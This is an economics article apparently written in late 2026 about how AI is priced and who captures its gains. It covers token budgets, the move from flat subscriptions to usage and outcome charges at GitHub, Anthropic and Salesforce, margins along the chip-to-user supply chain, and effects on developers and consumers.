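Most engineers probably spend much less than the cap. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited by Huang and colleagues, Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day.

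Other companies have set very different limits. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50, most of which had a hard cap. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, which some of its heaviest users spent in four days. Budgets at Workday and the payments company Stripe were about $2,000. A cybersecurity company gave junior staff $800 and senior staff up to $4,000, but going over only led to a conversation with a manager. A travel company with 1,500 employees and AI spending of just under $10 million a year changed its default model from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, though employees could still choose Opus.

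Some of the earlier spending was wasteful. Early in 2026, companies including Meta and Salesforce encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. One Meta employee built a leaderboard of the heaviest users, and colleagues had agents do research for hours just to climb it. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Huang and colleagues argue that poor incentives caused these problems, that most companies never had them, and that budgets for the second half of 2026 were not in serious danger. Their interviews support the first two points. The forecast looks weaker because token spending on Ramp flattened within two months, although spending that Ramp doesn't track may have kept growing. SemiAnalysis also sells investors a model of AI revenue.

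### Is a larger bill bad for the buyer?

A company that pays more for AI may still be saving money. Suppose it pays a contractor $3 per invoice to process 1,000 invoices a month, and an agent can do the work for 40 cents per invoice. Staff time for checking and corrections costs another $600 a month. The monthly AI bill rises from nothing to $400, but the total cost falls from $3,000 to $1,000. If the agent later needs twice as many tokens, the AI bill doubles to $800 and the company still saves $1,600 a month.

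The saving is easy to see in this case because the company stops paying the contractor. It is harder to see when AI saves time for salaried staff, because the company pays for tokens every month while its payroll stays the same. The company gains only if people use the time for something useful. If an engineer's work is worth what Uber pays for it, an engineer with two tools at Uber's cap would have to produce about 11% more to cover the cost, equal to roughly four and a half hours' work in a 40-hour week.

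Huang and colleagues heard of much larger gains. An Amazon recruiter said that filling senior engineering jobs now takes half the six to nine months it used to, and an employee of a data company said that a week's work now takes a few hours. These are people's own accounts of their best examples. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so a company can judge its return better by measuring finished work than by asking staff how much time they think they saved.

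Even when AI is worth its total cost, using it for the least valuable tasks may cost more than it is worth. The table shows an employee whose time is worth $100 an hour and who uses AI for the most valuable tasks first.

| Monthly token spending | Extra hours saved | Value of those hours | Gain after paying for the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500 | 20 | $2,000 | +$1,500 |
| Second $500 | 5 | $500 | $0 |
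| Third $500 | 1 | $100 | −$400 |

The company would be $400 better off with a cap of $1,000, but the manager might miss this because the full $1,500 saves $2,600 worth of time. The same cap could be too low for another employee, who might save ten hours with the third $500, so it makes sense for Uber to allow exceptions. One airline that Huang and colleagues interviewed sets each project's token budget according to the revenue it expects the project to bring in.

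Whether a higher bill leaves a company worse off depends on why it rose. If the bill doubles because staff found twice as many worthwhile tasks, the company is probably better off, but if an agent keeps failing and starting again, the company pays more for the same result. A new tokenizer that splits the same text into 30% more tokens also makes the buyer worse off, unless the model that comes with it does better work or needs fewer steps.

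## Why are flat subscriptions being replaced by usage charges?

A customer on a flat subscription pays the same whether an agent finishes a task on the first attempt or the tenth, and the vendor pays for the extra tokens. In 2026 many vendors stopped accepting that risk and began charging for heavy use.

Flat fees suit conventional software because even its heaviest users cost little to serve. If a program costs 10 cents a month to run for a typical user and $2 for the most active one, a vendor charging $20 a month makes money on both. Metering would annoy customers and recover little money.

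### Five expensive users

A hypothetical AI program has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them cost $5 each to serve. The other five run agents all day and cost $400 each. The vendor takes in $2,000 a month and spends $475 + $2,000 = $2,475, so it loses $475.

A fee of $24.75 would cover the cost if everyone stayed. But suppose 40 of the light users cancel because the program isn't worth that much to them. The remaining 60 subscribers pay $1,485 and cost $2,275, so the loss grows to $790. The increase to $24.75 reduces the loss only if no more than 24 light users leave. The heavy users stay because they each get $400 of computing for $24.75. To break even with 60 subscribers, the vendor would have to charge $37.92, which would drive out more light users. Insurers call this problem adverse selection.

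The vendor has four main alternatives:

- a cap, which stops the service once a subscriber has cost $100 in a month
- tiers, with a $20 plan for light users and a $200 plan for heavy ones
- a $20 fee that includes $20 of computing, with anything beyond that charged at cost
- a pure usage charge of cost plus 20%

The table assumes that nobody leaves and that only the cap changes how much people use.

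| Pricing | Light user pays | Heavy user pays | Vendor's monthly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $20 | $20 | −$475 |
| Flat fee with a cap | $20 | $20, for a quarter of the use | +$1,025 |
| Tiers | $20 | $200 | +$425 |
| Fee plus usage charge | $20 | $400 | +$1,425 |
| Pure usage charge | $6 | $480 | +$495 |

Heavy users lose under every alternative, though a cap limits their usage instead of raising their bill. Light users gain only from the pure usage charge. Under the other arrangements they still pay $20 for $5 of computing, and with tiers part of that money subsidises the heavy users. Tiers also need a cap on the cheaper plan, or the heavy users would stay on it.

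In practice, a usage charge would lead heavy users to drop tasks that are worth hardly anything to them. Under a flat fee they run these tasks because each extra one costs them nothing. With a fee plus usage charge, the vendor would lose no profit even if all five heavy users left, because it sells them computing at cost and makes its entire $1,425 profit from the light users.

### How GitHub Copilot changed

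GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, sells an AI coding assistant called GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. GitHub Copilot's paid plans used to include a set number of "premium requests" each month, and a request could be a quick question or hours of work by an agent.

GitHub first introduced weekly token limits to control long sessions in which several agents work in parallel. On 20 April 2026 it tightened its limits, paused new sign-ups for the Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 Pro plan. The newest Opus model remained in the $39 Pro+ plan, which has more than five times Pro's limits. GitHub said that just a few requests now often cost it more than the subscriber's monthly fee.

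Turning away paying customers can limit losses. In the example above, each new heavy user on the flat fee would add $380 to the monthly loss. The free plan stayed open to new users (GitHub, 2026), presumably because its limits keep the cost of each user low. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reports that internal documents suggested the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled since January.

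The following week GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with "AI Credits" on 1 June. Copilot would then charge for tokens at each model's list price. No plan's price changed, and each came with credits worth its monthly fee, so a $10 plan included $10 of tokens. Simple code completions stayed free. GitHub also ended the option to continue with a cheaper model after running out of premium requests.

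Copilot moved from the first row of the table to something like the fourth. Programmers who mostly use code completions pay the same as before, but Willison's sqlite-utils release candidate, which used $149.25 of tokens at list prices, would have taken almost 15 months of Pro credits. As the change took effect, some users reported using up a month's allowance in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026).

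GitHub eased the change for existing business customers by giving them extra credits from June to August: $30 with each $19 Business seat and $70 with each $39 Enterprise seat. When that offer ended, seat prices were due to stay the same while the credits fell by 37% and 44% respectively. A price index based only on seat prices would not reflect the reduction in credits.

In mid-June GitHub began to reopen sign-ups (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). Subscribers who ran out of credits could now upgrade for the difference in price or pay for the extra usage. Once heavy users paid for their own tokens, GitHub no longer had the same reason to keep them out. OpenAI and the coding-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf also moved towards credits, quotas or token-based charges in the spring.

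### Why Fable 5 stayed in some subscriptions

Competition can slow the move to usage charges. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it included the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic expected very high demand and said it would make Fable a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity.

The schedule soon changed when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5. It restored access on 1 July, after the US government lifted export controls. Subscribers could then use the model for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). Around that time, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar ability, generally available and temporarily removed one of its own usage limits. Anthropic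 postponed the end of Fable access again, to 19 July.

Then it abandoned the plan, but only for its more expensive subscriptions. From 20 July, subscribers with Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, or premium Team seats could still use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit. Those with the $20 Pro plan or standard Team seats received a one-time $100 credit and had to pay for any further use. Willison used $82.92 of tokens on his first day with Fable, so the credit would have covered little more than one such day.

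Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from Sol made the original plan unworkable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also gives competition as the likely reason. Anthropic cited capacity, and more chips may have helped, but the timing fits competition better.

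The Decoder also reports that Anthropic cut regular limits by 33% on the same day. This ended a temporary 50% bonus, so limits fell from 150% of their normal level back to 100%. It still felt like a cut to subscribers who had got used to the bonus.

The division between plans stayed the same after Fable 5.2 came out in November, apart from some temporary launch offers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* notes that Fable uses up the weekly limit faster than other models. Even the flat plans therefore meter usage in a sense, although they count it against an allowance instead of adding it to the bill.

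### How large is the subsidy?

Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, estimated that 30 days of using his coding agents would have cost him $1,199.79 at Anthropic's list prices and $980.37 at OpenAI's, but he paid each company $100.

Any loss Anthropic made on him was less than $1,100, because the list price includes Anthropic's margin on top of the cost of serving him. The table shows the result under three hypothetical gross margins on tokens sold at list price.

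| Gross margin at list price | Cost of serving Willison | Result on his $100 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $600 | −$500 |
| 75% | $300 | −$200 |
| 92% | $96 | +$4 |

Anthropic would need a margin of almost 92% to break even on Willison, so it probably subsidised him, but by much less than $1,100. Its cost may be lower still if he often worked when chips would otherwise have been idle.

The plan as a whole could still be profitable. With a 75% margin, Anthropic breaks even if the average subscriber uses $400 of tokens a month at list prices. Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user, and many people who pay $100 a month probably use much less than he does. If so, their subscriptions pay for part of his usage. If most subscribers use as much as he does, Anthropic has to cover the loss with money from investors or other products.

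Large companies don't get this deal. Willison found that Anthropic had changed its Enterprise plan to $20 per seat plus tokens at list price. A company whose employee used Claude as much as Willison did would pay about $1,220 a month instead of $100. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026.

This looks like the versioning that Shapiro and Varian describe. A company with highly paid programmers will pay far more for a coding agent than a person spending their own money. Individuals who like a tool may also persuade their employers to buy it, which makes it easier for the seller to justify losing money on them.

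Subscriptions for individuals even became more generous in October. According to Willison, Anthropic and then OpenAI began giving people on their $100, $200 and $500 plans credits equal to the plan's price, to spend on running the models in their own programs. So both companies charged businesses by the token while competing for individuals with better flat plans.

### Fewer people, fewer seats

Charging by the seat works when the number of people who use a program is a reliable measure of how much a firm gets from it. AI agents make that measure less reliable. Suppose a firm has 100 salespeople with Salesforce seats at $175 a month, or $17,500 a month. If agents take over the routine work and the firm keeps only 60 seats, Salesforce receives $10,500 a month. Its system still handles as many of the firm's customers as before, and Salesforce also has to pay for the agents' tokens.

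Salesforce could raise the seat price to about $292 to recover the $7,000, but that would give the firm a reason to cut more seats. It could also charge for what the agents do. At $2 per conversation, 3,500 conversations a month would bring in the same amount.

Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation for Agentforce, the AI agents it announced in 2024. Martin reports in *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* that customers found this inflexible and weren't sure whether they would have to pay for conversations that achieved nothing. Salesforce later argued that different jobs should have different prices, just as people pay a lawyer $300 an hour and a neighbour's teenager $30 an hour to mow the lawn. In May 2025 it introduced a price of 10 cents per action (Salesforce, 2025). At that price, a conversation with three actions costs 30 cents, and one with 20 actions costs $2, the same as under the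 original pricing.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, later moved back towards per-user pricing. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that customers wanted predictable bills, and that Benioff thought AI could justify charging three to four times as much. In July 2026 Salesforce added another option, a charge for each problem that a new customer service agent resolves. The following month Benioff said the company was "still trapped in some ways in old per user pricing models" (Wilkinson, 2026, *Salesforce’s Outcome-Based Pricing*).

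Salesforce now sells AI by user, by agent, by usage and by result, and two years of pricing changes suggest it hasn't found one method that suits all its customers. Some customers do accept usage charges, as half of Agentforce's bookings in the quarter to July came from customers who bought more credits after using their first ones.

### Paying for results

A charge per result moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the vendor. If each attempt costs the vendor 50 cents, it has to charge at least 78 cents per success to cover its costs when 64% of attempts succeed, and $1.25 when only 40% do. The buyer still pays for failed attempts through the price of successful ones, but the vendor has a good reason to reduce failures.

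According to CX Foundation (2026), businesses with mostly simple queries may pay significantly more when charged per resolved query than under usage pricing. At $2 per resolved query, a query that needs three actions costs almost seven times the 30 cents it would cost at 10 cents per action.

The buyer and the vendor also have to agree on what counts as success. Salesforce doesn't charge if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback, but many dissatisfied customers do neither. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* imagines a shopper who gives up on the agent and buys furniture from a competitor. Because the shopper didn't complain, the vendor counts the conversation as resolved and charges the shop $2.

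For example, an agent might handle 1,000 conversations, solving 600 and passing 200 to a human. In the other 200, the customer gives up without saying so. If the contract counts those 200 as resolved, the shop pays for 800 resolutions at $2 each. It owes $1,600, or $2.67 for each problem the agent solved. A contract that required customers to confirm the solution would count too few resolutions, because many satisfied customers would never reply.

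How a company defines a resolution can change what its customers pay. When Salesforce announced the new pricing, it said Agentforce had resolved 70% of 4.3 million enquiries on its help site. In August it reported more than 5 million conversations, with 64% resolved autonomously. If both figures used the same definition, the agent resolved only about a quarter of the roughly 700,000 conversations added in between. It seems more likely that Salesforce counted differently. At $2 per resolution, the difference between 64% and 70% is worth $120,000 on a million conversations.

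Martin notes that vendors face a risk too, since people could repeatedly use an agent, claim to be dissatisfied, and leave the vendor to pay for the tokens.

Sales are harder to attribute to an agent than solved problems. Wilkinson describes a Salesforce customer whose agent contacts inactive merchants 1,500 times a day to win them back. Some of those merchants would have returned anyway. The customer could estimate how many by not contacting a random group. If 8% of that group return, compared with 12% of the merchants the agent contacts, the agent caused only a third of the returns among the merchants it contacted. A customer charged for every return would then pay three times the per-return price for each merchant the agent won back.

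Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* warn that outcome-based contracts have spread faster than the standards they need. An expert interviewed by CIO Dive calls the increase in outcome pricing "more buzz than reality". Pegasystems, which sells automation software, charges a fixed fee for each completed case, such as a claim, and its finance chief says that completed work "cannot be disputed". This argument is more convincing for an insurance claim, which is either closed or not, than for a conversation with an unhappy shopper.

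### Bills that are hard to predict

The main objection to usage charges is that buyers can't plan for them. Suppose a firm has 20 employees who normally use $100 of tokens a month each, so it expects a bill of $2,000. One month, three of them leave agents running on a large project and use $1,500 each. The bill comes to $6,200, whereas with a flat subscription of $100 per employee it would still have been $2,000.

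A consultant quoted by Martin compared Salesforce's credits to a 1991 mobile phone plan on which "every month's bill was an adventure". Ian Gotts, who runs the software company Elements.cloud, told Salesforce Ben in 2025 that customers didn't want to sign a blank cheque and were asking for caps.

Vendors reply that they now offer those caps. GitHub lets companies set budgets for the whole business, a department or a single user, and block further use when the credits run out. It also showed customers a preview of their new bill before the change.

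Companies can share credits among their staff too, which helps when usage is uneven. A firm with 100 Business seats at $19 has $1,900 of credits. If 95 people use $5 each and five use $200 each, the total is $1,475 and the firm pays nothing extra. With separate allowances, the five heavy users would exceed theirs by $181 each, or $905 in total.

A cap answers only part of the objection, because it makes the bill predictable but can stop an agent halfway through a job. People also need to see what they are using. Copilot users at companies that hadn't set individual budgets couldn't see how many credits they had spent until 20 July, seven weeks after the new billing began, when GitHub announced the feature in *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026). Willison complains that AI developers in general still don't make it easy enough to set a strict spending limit for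 a program that uses their models.

One valid argument for flat fees is that a large vendor can bear unpredictable usage more easily than a small customer, because a heavy month for one customer often coincides with a light month for another. But customers who pay a flat fee have little reason to avoid waste. A per-seat fee that includes a usage allowance is a reasonable compromise, since most people get a fixed bill and only the heaviest users have to think about the cost of another task.

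### Free users, advertising and data

Most people who use chatbots pay no subscription. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and about 50 million consumers paid for it. If the paying users spend $20 a month each, they bring in $1 billion a month. Serving the other 850 million would cost $85 million a month at 10 cents each, or $850 million at $1 each. Free plans therefore depend on keeping the cost per user very low.

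Vendors can offer free access by using cheaper models and setting tight limits. Google gives free users Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its family, and Anthropic doesn't offer Fable on its free plan. Some free services have closed, including GitHub Models, which let programmers try models from many companies and run them in automated jobs. GitHub gave no reason, but Willison suspects that coding agents had made free or subsidised tokens too expensive to offer. Free trials also attract abuse. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who exploit trials and sometimes use stolen credit cards to sell tokens below list price.

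Advertising can cover the cost of short answers more easily than that of long tasks. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per thousand views, or 1 cent each. One advertisement would more than cover an answer that costs a fifth of a cent. An agent's task that costs 25 cents would need 25 advertisements, and the user probably isn't looking at the screen while the agent works. Google also plans to use Hydrogen for the AI features in its search engine, which advertising already funds.

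Customers can also lower their bills by sharing their data. Meta gives developers who do this a discount of 92% on input tokens and 95% on output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2. With the discount, a developer who uses 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month pays $12 instead of $167.50.

The $155.50 difference isn't necessarily what the data is worth to Meta. Many developers would never have paid the full price, so Meta gives up less than the full discount, and it may also want to win customers from OpenAI and Google. The offer may be an easy choice for someone building a game, but a developer whose program handles medical records would have to refuse it or find another model. If the data comes from the developer's own users, those users benefit only if the developer passes on some of the discount.

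## Who keeps the money that automation saves?

Every company between the chip factory and the user can keep a saving or pass it on. The gain generally goes to whoever controls something scarce and hard to replace. When several sellers offer much the same thing, they have to pass the gain on to their buyers to stay competitive.

A hypothetical firm pays a contractor $100 for a job that an AI agent could do. The chips, electricity and software for the job would cost $20 to supply, so automation would save $80. The table shows who keeps that $80 in four markets.

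| Market | What the firm pays | Who keeps the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI developer, many chip makers | Almost $100 | The AI developer |
| Many AI developers, one chip maker | Almost $100 | The chip maker |
| Many of both | $20 | The firm |
| Many of both, and the firm has many rivals | $20 | The firm's customers |

If there is only one chip maker, the developers may compete fiercely and still be unable to offer the job for much less than $100, because the chips cost them almost that much. If the firm's rivals use the same agent, the firm and its rivals all end up cutting their prices. In every case, the contractor loses $100 of income, minus whatever they earn from other work instead.

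A shortage of chips can have the same effect as a single seller, even if there are dozens of chip owners. If the existing chips can do 1,000 jobs a month and firms want 1,500 done, the owners can raise the price until 500 of the jobs are no longer worth automating.

### What each stage earns

Nvidia designs most of the GPUs used for AI. The table compares its latest quarter with results for a cloud company, an AI developer and an established software vendor. The Microsoft and Salesforce figures come from older annual reports.

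| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | +$77.5bn | +$65.3bn |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $281.7bn | 69% | +$128.5bn | +$101.8bn |
| Anthropic | Quarter to September 2026 | $17.0bn | Not published | −$0.6bn | −$23.3bn |
| Salesforce | Year to January 2025 | $37.9bn | 77% | +$7.2bn | +$6.2bn |

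Nvidia keeps 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. Its gross margin was 73.4% a year earlier, and it has since doubled its sales without lowering that margin, as one would expect from the seller of something scarce. But it expects its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

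Microsoft's results mix its cloud business with Office and Windows. Amazon reports its cloud business separately, and its operating profit there was 37% of sales in 2024. Cloud companies own scarce data centres, but most of them must buy Nvidia's chips. Google runs its models on its own chips, so it avoids part of Nvidia's markup.

Salesforce has the highest gross margin in the table but an operating margin of only 19%, because it spends so much on selling. A high gross margin doesn't therefore mean shareholders keep the money. Established vendors still have some pricing power, but AI features add to their costs.

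### Anthropic's two losses

Most of Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in one quarter, on revenue of $17.0 billion, did not come from selling below cost. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, attributes $21.9 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. If an investor lends $100 and the promised shares come to be worth $200, the company records a loss of $100 but pays out no cash. Existing shareholders do give up a valuable part of the company, but that is a cost of raising money.

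The operating loss was much smaller, at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. One of the two main causes was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, according to the company's November filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

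The other cause is better evidence about bargaining power. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, about half of its computing and infrastructure spending for the quarter. These contracts cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, though the company doesn't give the difference. If long-term contracts would have been a third cheaper, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra because it needed the chips quickly.

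Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports Anthropic's estimate that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.4% of what revenue would otherwise have been. Anthropic's effective price on Ramp fell much further, but that figure also reflects caching and customers choosing cheaper models.

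Nobody outside Anthropic can say what it earns on each token. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the company's filing gives neither the number of tokens processed nor the cost of producing them. Before the filing appeared, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That estimate now looks low, because all of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including any on training, came to 48% of revenue that quarter, leaving 52% before any other direct costs.

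### Following $100

Published margins roughly illustrate where the money goes when a customer pays Anthropic $100 for its coding tool. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $58 of every $100 of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. The example assumes that Anthropic rents all of this from a cloud company with Amazon's 37% operating margin, and that half of the cloud company's costs are for Nvidia chips.

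| Where the $100 goes | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, sales and other costs | $45 |
| Anthropic's operating result | −$3 |
| Cloud company's operating profit | $22 |
| Cloud company's power, buildings, staff and other costs | $18 |
| Nvidia's operating profit | $12 |
| Nvidia's costs, including what it pays to have chips made | $6 |

The cloud company and Nvidia together make $34, while Anthropic loses $3. The split depends heavily on the assumptions. If the cloud company earned only 20% on AI contracts, its profit would fall to $12 and Nvidia's would rise to about $16, because more of the $58 would go on chips. In reality, Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google, and Nvidia earns nothing on those. The $58 includes the cost of developing future models, so it overstates the cost of serving this customer.

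Part of the $45 can also go to the cloud companies. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a sales cost. The size of that cut isn't public.

If the customer instead buys from an independent tool company that spends $70 of the $100 on Anthropic's tokens, every amount in the table shrinks by 30%. The tool company has the remaining $30 for its other costs and profit.

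### A markup at every stage

A chain of companies with market power can charge users more than a single company that controls every stage would. In the earlier example, a single company would charge $55 for a program that costs $10 per user per year to serve.

Now a software vendor with no rivals sells the program but rents the model inside it from a developer that also has no rivals. The developer charges w dollars per user per year. The vendor treats this as its serving cost and sets its price at

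p = (100 + w) / 2

so (100 − w) / 2 thousand people subscribe. The developer earns w − 10 on each of them and does best at w = $55. The vendor then adds its own markup and charges $77.50. A cloud company with no rivals would add a third.

| Arrangement | Price | Users | Combined profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company does everything | $55.00 | 45,000 | $2.03m | $1.01m |
| Developer and vendor | $77.50 | 22,500 | $1.52m | $0.25m |
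| Cloud company, developer and vendor | $88.75 | 11,250 | $0.89m | $0.06m |

The extra markups hurt the companies as well as the users, because each company ignores the sales that the others lose because of its markup. Economists call this double marginalisation. Competition at any stage removes that stage's markup. Two companies can also avoid the problem with a contract, such as one in which the vendor pays the developer a large fixed fee and a low price per token.

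Model developers can also sell directly to users. Anthropic made 21% of its revenue from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, and it can base subscription prices on what the tokens cost it to produce. An independent coding-tool company that pays list price would struggle to match a $100 plan on which someone like Willison uses more than $1,000 of tokens. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot, which gives Cursor more control over its costs.

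Direct selling also makes a developer compete with its own customers. According to Sacra, Forbes reported that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Developers are also trying to avoid paying their suppliers' markups. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services but is increasingly leasing equipment itself, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom.

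### What business customers gain

Businesses that buy AI have so far made little extra profit from it. In the survey that Tinkoff and colleagues published for McKinsey in August 2026, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, a share no higher than before. That figure includes even very small effects, and respondents often have to guess what profit would have been without AI.

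The other 63% haven't necessarily wasted their money. A firm whose rivals all adopt the same tool may have to pass its whole saving on to its customers. If ten accounting firms each cut the cost of a tax return from $300 to $200, and competition then lowers their price by $100, none of them reports higher profits, but each client saves $100. To distinguish this from a tool that doesn't work, researchers would need evidence that the firms' prices fell.

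There is some sign that automation's savings reach buyers in freelance work, but little in software, where producer prices for applications rose in early 2026. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on the platform Upwork before and after ChatGPT came out. Those in the most affected occupations, such as writing, had about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Unless the kind of job changed, clients therefore paid roughly 3% less per job, a saving that came at the workers' expense. The effect is small, and it comes from the early months of a much weaker technology.

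Some benefits show up in neither profits nor prices. Sacra cites a claim by the consulting firm PwC that it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. The insurer's customers get an answer sooner even if the premium stays the same.

### Developers' pay and jobs

A programmer who produces twice as much with AI doesn't automatically earn more. Employers raise pay when they would otherwise lose people to a rival, and a tool that makes every programmer twice as productive doesn't make any one of them harder to replace. If employers want 50% more software, they need a quarter fewer programmers (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). They need more programmers only if they want more than twice as much software.

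So far, the clearest effect is on people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Pay changed much less, so employers seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less.

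Other causes probably contributed. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit whole firms and still found a decline among young people in occupations exposed to AI, but their method can't rule out every other explanation.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers, including software developers, to their pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, but two years after ChatGPT's launch their earnings and hours had not measurably changed. The study predates the coding agents of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what happens once AI writes most of a company's code.

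Workers with rare skills can earn a great deal. Anthropic's staff appear to have received roughly $1 billion in stock-based pay in the third quarter, based on the gap between the company's reported loss and its adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges.

### Consumers and the historical record

Consumers have probably gained more from AI than they have paid for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, or roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. The main sellers took in about $7 billion from American customers in 2024, so users kept more than 90% of the two amounts combined. This may overstate the users' share, because people tend to demand more to give something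 up than they would pay to get it.

If software producers kept only a small share of the savings from automation, that would be normal by historical standards. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain to society from innovation between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from how profits and productivity moved together in US nonfarm businesses. He estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first, and that their share then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy them, falling below 1% after ten years.

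Nvidia's current profits are hard to fit into this pattern. At its latest quarterly rate, the company makes an operating profit of $310 billion a year. If that were 7% of the gain from AI, the gain would have to be $4.4 trillion a year, about a seventh of everything the United States produces. It is more likely that Nvidia is keeping a larger share than innovators usually do, or that its customers are paying now for gains they expect later. (The comparison is crude, since Nordhaus counts only profit above a normal return on capital.)

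AI may differ from earlier innovations because each use needs scarce equipment. Once a better way of organising a factory became known, other firms could adopt it without paying its inventor. An AI model uses chips for every answer, so the owners of the chips can charge each time. Frontier models also cost so much to develop that few companies can try. But rivals have copied AI models unusually fast, and open-weight developers give theirs away.

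### Will suppliers keep the gains?

The case that a few suppliers will keep the gains is strongest for chips and data centres. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. A company in this position has to keep buying from its suppliers even if its customers force it to cut prices.

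The three big cloud companies are especially well placed to gain. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing. They also resell its models, and Google sells competing ones. But income from such contracts depends on the customer's ability to pay. Roytburg reports that, according to Morgan Stanley, up to $300 billion of bonds that finance smaller cloud companies could be at risk if token prices fall.

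Competition looks stronger among AI developers. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for running models fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while the combined share of the four largest sellers fell from about 95% to 81%. Four companies with that much of the market could still keep prices high if they avoided undercutting each other, but the price war between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that they compete on price.

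The evidence so far supports both positions, at different stages of the supply chain. Buyers are getting much of the gain from better models and software, while the owners of scarce chips are getting a large part of what buyers still pay. High margins give Nvidia's customers a strong reason to design their own chips, and Google already has its own. If enough new supply arrives, users should benefit here too, as they did in the history Nordhaus describes, though data centres take years to build.

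This could change if AI speeds up AI research enough. A developer with a small lead might then extend it faster than rivals can copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this as Anthropic's core business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer that pulled far ahead could price its best model like the single seller in the first row of the table. Rivals with older models would still limit what it could charge for ordinary work.

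### Who can afford the best models?

Small firms can buy very capable models for little money. Du compares Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 per million input tokens in 2025, with the original GPT-4, which cost $30 two years earlier and did worse on most benchmarks. A plumber can now pay a few cents a job to use a better model than a bank could buy in 2023. Kharazian makes a similar point to Phillips about businesses in general: "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done."

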